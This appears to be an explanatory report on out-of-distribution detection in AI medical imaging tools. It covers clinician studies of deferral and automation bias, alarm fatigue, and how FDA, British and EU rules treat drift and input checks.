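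A hospital updated an AI tool that measures lung nodules on CT. When staff compared the old and new versions on the same scans, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up plan.

The scans were identical, so an OOD detector that compared them with the training images would have had nothing to detect. Running both versions on a fixed set of local scans revealed the change, but someone would have to measure the nodules independently to determine which version was right.

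### How do clinicians respond when an AI defers?

We found no reader studies of OOD flags, so we have no direct evidence of how a warning that an image is unfamiliar affects a diagnosis. The nearest evidence comes from systems that withhold doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested one on 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

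The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and chose treatments. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were likely to do harm. About 11% of the withheld predictions were in fact correct, to imitate an imperfect detector. The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction:

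| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. Some may have assumed a condition was absent when the AI showed no prediction for it, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn their attention to other diagnoses.

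Untreated conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with unaided decisions because tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. But the test favored the AI in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real detector could do.

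Bondi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the wildlife photographs. They showed people images the model had deferred on and varied whether people were told of the deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. Telling people about the deferral without showing the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. Each photograph needed only one yes-or-no answer, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw some predictions and not others for the same patient. A chest X-ray program that reports ten findings and withholds two would be closer to the clinical study.

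*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated an AI that refers both suspicious and uncertain mammograms to a radiologist without revealing its own classification. The radiologists' decisions came from past screening without AI, so the simulation assumes they would read a referred mammogram the same way. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on that kind of assumption.

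Showing uncertainty alongside the output is another option. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of AI outlines on spinal MRI. When they saw uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They also rated the quality of the outlines higher, although showing uncertainty does not improve an outline. More trust and faster review are good only if physicians still catch the bad outlines, and these measures don't show whether they did.

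### Too many alarms

Frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore the correct ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and 30 found mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding in the skull. Only 18% found its false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% agreed that the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. About a third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Some complained that its results arrived after they had dictated their reports, which could also happen with a slow out-of-distribution detector such as DIsoN.

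A radiologist can check a disease alert by looking at the scan, but an OOD flag may be harder to judge. A knee in a chest X-ray queue is obvious, but a radiologist who gets a flag for a slight change in image noise may see an ordinary film. Unless the flag comes with a reason, such as a new scanner model or a patient outside the approved age range, the radiologist can't tell a false alarm from a correct one and has little chance of learning when to take the flags seriously.

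### When no flag appears

A detector could also make clinicians less careful with the images it does not flag. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, 4 of the 65 radiologists said they looked less thoroughly at a scan after the AI had marked it negative. The true number could be higher, since people may not notice or admit this habit.

Experiments show that experience does not fully protect readers from misleading AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a mammography study in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed. Other studies in the review described clinicians who dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI.

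None of this measures what happens when an OOD detector lets an image through. The risk may be greatest with a good detector. In the internal liver test, a radiologist who checked the 341 unflagged outlines would have found none that needed major editing. After months of such results, many people would stop looking closely, and they could then miss failures that the detector lets through after a scanner or software update.

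## What does the US regulator ask for, and what do European and British rules require?

A manufacturer or a hospital can add an OOD detector to an imaging system, but hospitals rarely have the training images or access to the model's internal features, so the decision mostly falls to manufacturers. Regulators can influence that decision through research, advice or legal duties, but manufacturers are only obliged to follow the legal duties.

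The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) researches out-of-distribution detection, but this work does not specify what manufacturers should include in their products. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists projects by the agency's device laboratories on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, on drift, and on evaluating models across hospitals. FDA warns there that data unlike any used in a model's development can lead to unexpected outputs. Zamzmi and colleagues' control-chart experiments also came largely from an FDA laboratory.

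### Three routes to the American market

What the FDA can require of a device depends partly on how the device reaches the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and test performance.

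This comparison gives manufacturers little reason to add an OOD detector. If the older device has no detector, the new device can be equivalent without one.

There are two other main routes. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through a De Novo request, in which FDA creates a category for it. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The routes also differ in whether FDA can make a manufacturer monitor its device after sale:

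| Route | Typical device | When a monitoring plan is binding |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to a device on sale | Generally only if it is already a special control for that type of device |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, new type | If FDA makes it a special control |
| Premarket approval | High risk | If FDA makes it a condition of approval |

A special control is a requirement that applies to every device of a given type. When a company files a De Novo request for a new kind of AI tool for reading scans, FDA may decide that the tool is safe enough only with monitoring. It can then include a monitoring plan in the special controls for that type of device. Competitors that later bring out similar tools through 510(k) must also provide a plan. A condition of premarket approval, by contrast, applies only to the device that FDA approved.

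### What the 2025 draft guidance recommends

FDA's fullest advice on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft it issued on 7 January 2025. It covers what companies should include when they apply to sell a device. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and companies can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

In the passage closest to OOD detection, which covers the description of the model, FDA recommends that companies describe "any quality control criteria or algorithms" for the input data, including AI-based ones and those bought from other suppliers. It also recommends explaining how the quality measures suit the intended patients and setting. A company with an OOD detector would describe it here, but FDA doesn't recommend that companies without one build one.

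Software that only rejects blurred X-rays would also fit the description, although it does much less than an OOD detector.

FDA also recommends that companies explain how they chose any thresholds and describe the model in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent. Most of this information goes only to the agency. Companies can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. This may be one reason it is hard to tell from public documents which marketed products contain a detector.

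FDA's recommendations on labelling are closer to the idea of a validated scope. For software that takes images from other equipment, the label should list the compatible devices or their specifications, and acceptable imaging protocols. The label should also give known limitations and performance for important patient groups and for different sites and equipment. FDA gives the example of a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis.

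A manufacturer can describe a device's scope on its label, but someone still has to check each image against it. A hospital's purchasing team can confirm that its scanners are listed on the label, but a radiologist reading a scan two years later is unlikely to check whether a software version installed the week before is listed too.

### Testing before sale

The FDA recommends testing a model on data from sites that did not contribute to its development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends testing, in proportion to the risk, how well the model performs when its inputs change in reasonably foreseeable ways. Such testing could reduce the need for a detector by widening the range of inputs for which the model is validated and making the limits of that range clearer.

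Testing at three sites could still miss most of the equipment in use. For example, the mammography machines in Mackenzie and colleagues' British audit had at least 14 different combinations of model and software version. Testing one machine at each of three sites would cover at most three of those combinations.

The FDA wants results broken down by equipment, but a company needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a group only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Suppose the test includes 20 cancers imaged on one brand of scanner, and the AI finds 18. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A label reporting 90% would be accurate, but a hospital with that scanner would know little about how the AI will perform there.

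Another recommendation is that any exclusions from the test data should match the processing in the finished device. Suppose a company drops 50 of its 1,000 test images for poor quality, and the model is right on 912 of the remaining 950, or 96%. If it would have been right on only 20 of the 50 dropped images, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 93.2%. The 96% figure is fair only if the device in the clinic also rejects such images.

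This gives companies a modest incentive to build input checks, because a check lets them justify excluding images that would lower their results. It could also tempt them to set a strict check and report accuracy only on the images that pass.

FDA comes closest to recommending a check on every image when it advises companies on cybersecurity. It suggests that they implement "strict input verification checks" to confirm that data fit expected patterns, because an attacker might alter an image so that the model misclassifies it. An unaltered scan from an unusual scanner could fail the same check, but FDA doesn't extend the suggestion to that case.

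### What a monitoring plan would contain

The draft also covers what happens after sale. FDA accepts that testing beforehand may not fully control the risks, because hospitals, patients and equipment change. It says that manufacturers should monitor for changes in performance and in the inputs, and it lists possible parts of a plan:

- methods for detecting changes in the model's performance and judging their effect on safety
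- monitoring of possible causes, such as changes in patients, in how common a disease is, in the input data or in how people use the device
- checks for corrupted data, such as missing values and duplicate records
- a way to send out updates and corrections promptly
- a procedure for telling users what the monitoring found.

The FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for a 510(k), the route most AI devices take, but a company can include one to show how it controls a risk.

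Even where a plan is binding, it need not include an OOD detector. A company could look for shifts in input data by comparing each month's images with a reference set. That might reveal a scanner upgrade, but it would not warn a radiologist that the image on the screen is out of distribution.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer may want to change the model or its threshold. Some changes need a new application, which takes time. The Congressional Research Service describes an alternative that Congress authorised in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer states which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

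Such a plan could suit the problem in Grampian, where the mammography program needed a separate threshold after a software upgrade. The manufacturer could have specified in advance how it would calculate the new threshold and which tests the program had to pass, though it would still have needed a way to notice the upgrade.

### Duties that already apply

In the US, whichever route a device takes, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to FDA and run a quality system that deals with faults and their causes. FDA uses "must" for these duties but "should" in most of the draft.

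Reporting depends on somebody recognising that something went wrong. If an AI program scores a baby's healthy thymus as an abnormality, a doctor may ignore the result without reporting it. If it misses a cancer on images from an unfamiliar machine, the cancer may be found a year later, and nobody may connect the miss with the machine. An OOD detector could make such reports more useful by recording at the time that the image was unfamiliar.

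When FDA reviews a 510(k), it generally doesn't assess whether the company complies with the quality-system rules, but it may look at parts of the quality system that help show the device's performance will last.

### What has happened since the draft

The January 2025 draft was still not final at the start of October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, the lower of the agency's two priority lists. Finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The final version's recommendations would not be legally binding, because it would still be guidance.

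In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December 2025, the FDA noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which tools people use to monitor devices, how they combine automated checks with expert review, and what triggers a closer look. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinics.

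The request mentions detecting changes in inputs and outputs as part of managing drift. None of its questions is specifically about whether a device should flag a single unfamiliar image or withhold a result. The FDA said the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

A second consultation, in August 2026, covered generative AI, which includes models that write text such as radiology reports. It contained 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), highlights the question of whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale if a manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards.

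That exchange would make monitoring much more important. A weak monitor now adds to the protection from earlier tests, but if FDA relaxed those tests, the same monitor would have to catch problems that they used to catch. It is not clear that current methods are reliable enough for this. Rotalinti and colleagues report that the expert group convened by the British regulator considers reliable drift detection an open research problem when correct diagnoses are scarce or arrive late.

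The paper also raises the problem of models that a device maker buys from another company. Covington reports that FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that FDA asks how the maker could detect and respond to updates of the underlying model. An update could make a detector less reliable, as well as the device. Bennett and colleagues warned that their thresholds for liver outlines might stop working after a model update, and a hospital would have to know about the update to recalculate them.

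Any rules may be a long way off. The FDA raised the idea of change control plans in its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but did not issue final guidance on those plans for AI devices until August 2025. But it authorised the first plans as early as 2020, so policy can develop through individual decisions before guidance exists.

FDA is also paying for outside work. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a talk on 18 November 2026 by Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a non-profit medical device safety organisation. He said that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and was looking for American hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI.

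The project is about how devices perform over time, not about detecting unfamiliar images. It could still help OOD research, which often lacks evidence about which differences between scanners reduce a device's accuracy and which a detector can ignore. Many hospitals could gather this evidence by measuring the same device's accuracy on different scanners.

Schabacker also questioned how much a human check protects patients. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that an AI interprets, but a brief glance doesn't establish how often doctors catch the AI's serious mistakes. He advised hospitals to decide beforehand who may take a device offline. They would also need to decide this before acting on a run of OOD flags.

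### Does FDA need new powers?

Americans disagree about whether existing law is enough. FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after authorisation, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some people consider this a poor fit for AI. Congress has told FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after hospitals start using them. A senator's draft bill would give the agency new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

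Others argue that FDA's present powers are flexible enough, though FDA can also use some of that flexibility to regulate less. It can exempt a type of moderate-risk device from the 510(k) process, and it has considered doing this for several types of AI radiology device. The manufacturer of an exempt device would not send FDA an application, so FDA would have no description of the device's input checks to review before sale.

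FDA might not need new powers to require a detector for a particular type of device. It can already make a monitoring plan a special control, and it could try to do the same with a detector. The draft guidance doesn't propose this.

### British rules on drift

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. The most relevant duty, as Rotalinti and colleagues describe it, is a general requirement for developers to show that a device does its job in normal use throughout its life. A developer could try to meet this performance requirement with regular audits, a detector, a model that works on many scanners, or some combination of these.

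The expert group, whose recommendations are advisory, places the main responsibility for monitoring on the manufacturer. Regulators usually use audits and other obligations to check that the manufacturer has a suitable process, rather than monitoring devices continuously themselves. For hospital departments, the most practical British advice is the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance, which relies on records and audits.

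The group's definitions show how little of the problem an input detector can cover. Let X be the inputs, such as images, and y the correct answers. The group distinguishes three kinds of drift between an old batch of data and a new one:

- covariate drift, a change in P(X), such as new image processing
- target drift, a change in P(y), such as pneumonia becoming more common
- concept drift, a change in P(y | X), such as new criteria for diagnosing a disease from the same findings.

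An OOD detector looks only at X. A rule that required one would address covariate drift, and only some of that.

A rule would also need to define how much change is too much. Rotalinti and colleagues note that drift has no universal unit. A manufacturer might measure it by the fall in AUROC, the error in the model's probabilities or the number of patients whose care would change. These measures can lead to very different conclusions. In Grampian, for example, the mammography program had a high AUROC, but at its preset threshold it would have recalled nearly half the women.

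The group suggests setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, at levels that depend on the device's purpose. A sudden, large change in a tool that diagnoses or triages urgent patients might justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small change in a screening tool might only need closer monitoring and a planned adjustment.

British data protection law may matter too. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, published guidance in 2023 that covers AI devices using personal data. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that using patients' data can become unfair if drift leads to inaccurate results or unjustified harm. Drift may also raise questions under equality law if it disadvantages a protected group in access to care. So could a detector that withheld results from one ethnic group much more often than from others.

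### European rules

The two main laws that apply in the European Union are the Medical Device Regulation, which covers medical devices in general, and the AI Act, which adds rules for AI systems according to their risk. Rotalinti and colleagues expect AI medical devices to count as high-risk under the Act, because they already fall under EU product law and must pass a conformity assessment before sale. High-risk status brings legal duties for the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, such as a hospital.

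The Act entered into force in August 2024. Rotalinti and colleagues reported that, as of early 2026, many of its requirements were phasing in through August 2027. Amendments can change these dates, so manufacturers need to check the current text.

The Act covers, among other things, instructions for use, human oversight, robustness and monitoring after sale. A detector would help with each of these. The instructions can list which patients and scanners a device covers, and a detector could help enforce those limits image by image. Human oversight works better if the person in charge has some sign that a result is doubtful. For monitoring, the manufacturer could count the detector's flags each month and look for a rise.

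Robustness is less straightforward. A model is robust to a new scanner if it works equally well on that scanner's images. A detector that flags every one of those images may prevent harm, but it doesn't make the model any less fragile. A manufacturer that relied on the detector alone could end up with a safe device that gives some hospitals very few results.

Rotalinti and colleagues emphasise duties to monitor high-risk systems throughout their life, and they think that many of the Act's obligations address the risks that drift creates. They don't discuss whether those obligations would ever require a manufacturer to warn about a single unfamiliar image. If the obligations did require this, the division of duties would matter, because the manufacturer can build a warning but only the hospital can make sure that somebody responds to it.

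### The case for a required signal

A law could require every AI imaging device to signal when an image falls outside the device's validated scope. The main argument for this is that the device otherwise gives the doctor no hint, and a list of limits in a manual doesn't help a doctor who has no reason to suspect that an image exceeds them.

The manufacturer is also in the best position to provide the signal, because it knows which scanners, protocols and patients it tested the model on, and it has the training images and the model's features. Otherwise, thousands of hospitals would have to build their own checks with less information, and many probably would not.

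Competition may not solve the problem either. A detector makes a product look worse in a demonstration because it withholds results or raises alarms where a rival product gives an answer. A buyer would see the extra alarms but might never learn of the errors they prevented. If every manufacturer had to include a signal, none would lose sales by including one.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that there is no accepted test for an OOD detector. A detector's score depends on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. Suppose a detector catches 99% of images of the wrong body part but only 60% of images from new scanners. On a test with 900 wrong-body-part images and 100 new-scanner images, it catches 95% overall. With those numbers reversed, it catches 64%. A manufacturer that chose its own test images could therefore meet almost any target.

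The law would also have to specify whether the signal is meant to flag unfamiliar images or likely errors. Wong and colleagues found that the best detectors of unfamiliar ultrasound images were often not the best at finding the cases the model got wrong. A requirement to detect unfamiliar images might therefore lead manufacturers to choose a method worse at preventing misdiagnosis.

Even a fairly good detector can also make the whole system less safe if it falsely reassures radiologists. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors on out-of-scope images and 50 on familiar ones, and radiologists notice 80% of each, so they miss 12. A new detector then flags 6 of the 10 out-of-scope errors, and the radiologists correct all 6. If they stay as careful as before with unflagged images, they miss about 11 of the remaining 54 errors. But if the absence of a flag makes them slightly less careful, so that they notice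 only 70% of those errors, they miss about 16, compared with 12 before the detector was added.

There is little evidence on how large this effect is with OOD flags, so the example shows only that a small loss of attention could matter. The effect would be largest where most errors are on familiar images, because the detector doesn't catch those errors.

Requiring detectors would also add work for hospitals and manufacturers. A hospital group that reads 100,000 images a year with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 5,000 false alarms, which would take radiologists about 167 hours to review at two minutes each. Manufacturers would have to collect unfamiliar images, test the detector and repeat the work after updates, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. If the expense kept a useful device off the market, patients would avoid its errors but also lose its benefits.

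### A narrower requirement

These objections are much weaker against a check on recorded facts than against a learned detector. The device could compare the patient's age, the type of view, the scanner model, the software version and the main imaging settings with a list of what the manufacturer has tested. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers put much of this information on the label, and a rule could require them to put it in the software as well.

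Such a check is easy to test. An examiner could prepare 100 files with ages, views or scanner models outside the list and see whether the device flags them all. The check needs little computing power and can show a reason, such as "software version not tested", which is more useful to a radiologist than an unexplained score.

It would also cause false alarms, because many new software versions do no harm. The manufacturer could reduce these alarms by testing each new version and adding it to the list. The manufacturer has the knowledge to do this, and one test could serve every hospital with the same equipment. Missing or wrong entries in the image file would remain a weakness. The device could signal when an entry was missing, but it could not recognise a wrong age that looked plausible.

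The evidence does not yet support a general requirement for a learned detector as well. Regulators could reasonably start by requiring manufacturers to disclose whether a device has a detector, which kinds of image they tested it on, how many unfamiliar images it caught and how many familiar ones it flagged. Hospitals could then compare products, and researchers would learn how detectors perform outside published benchmarks.

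FDA could go further by using special controls for some types of device. For adult chest X-ray software, a control could specify a test with children's films, side views and films from several named scanners, with a separate target for each. Separate targets would stop a manufacturer from offsetting poor results on the scanners with good results on side views. The test images would have to stay secret, or manufacturers could train their detectors to recognise them. Even a secret test would cover only the kinds of change its designers had anticipated, so it would provide little evidence of how a detector would handle a disease that nobody had yet described.
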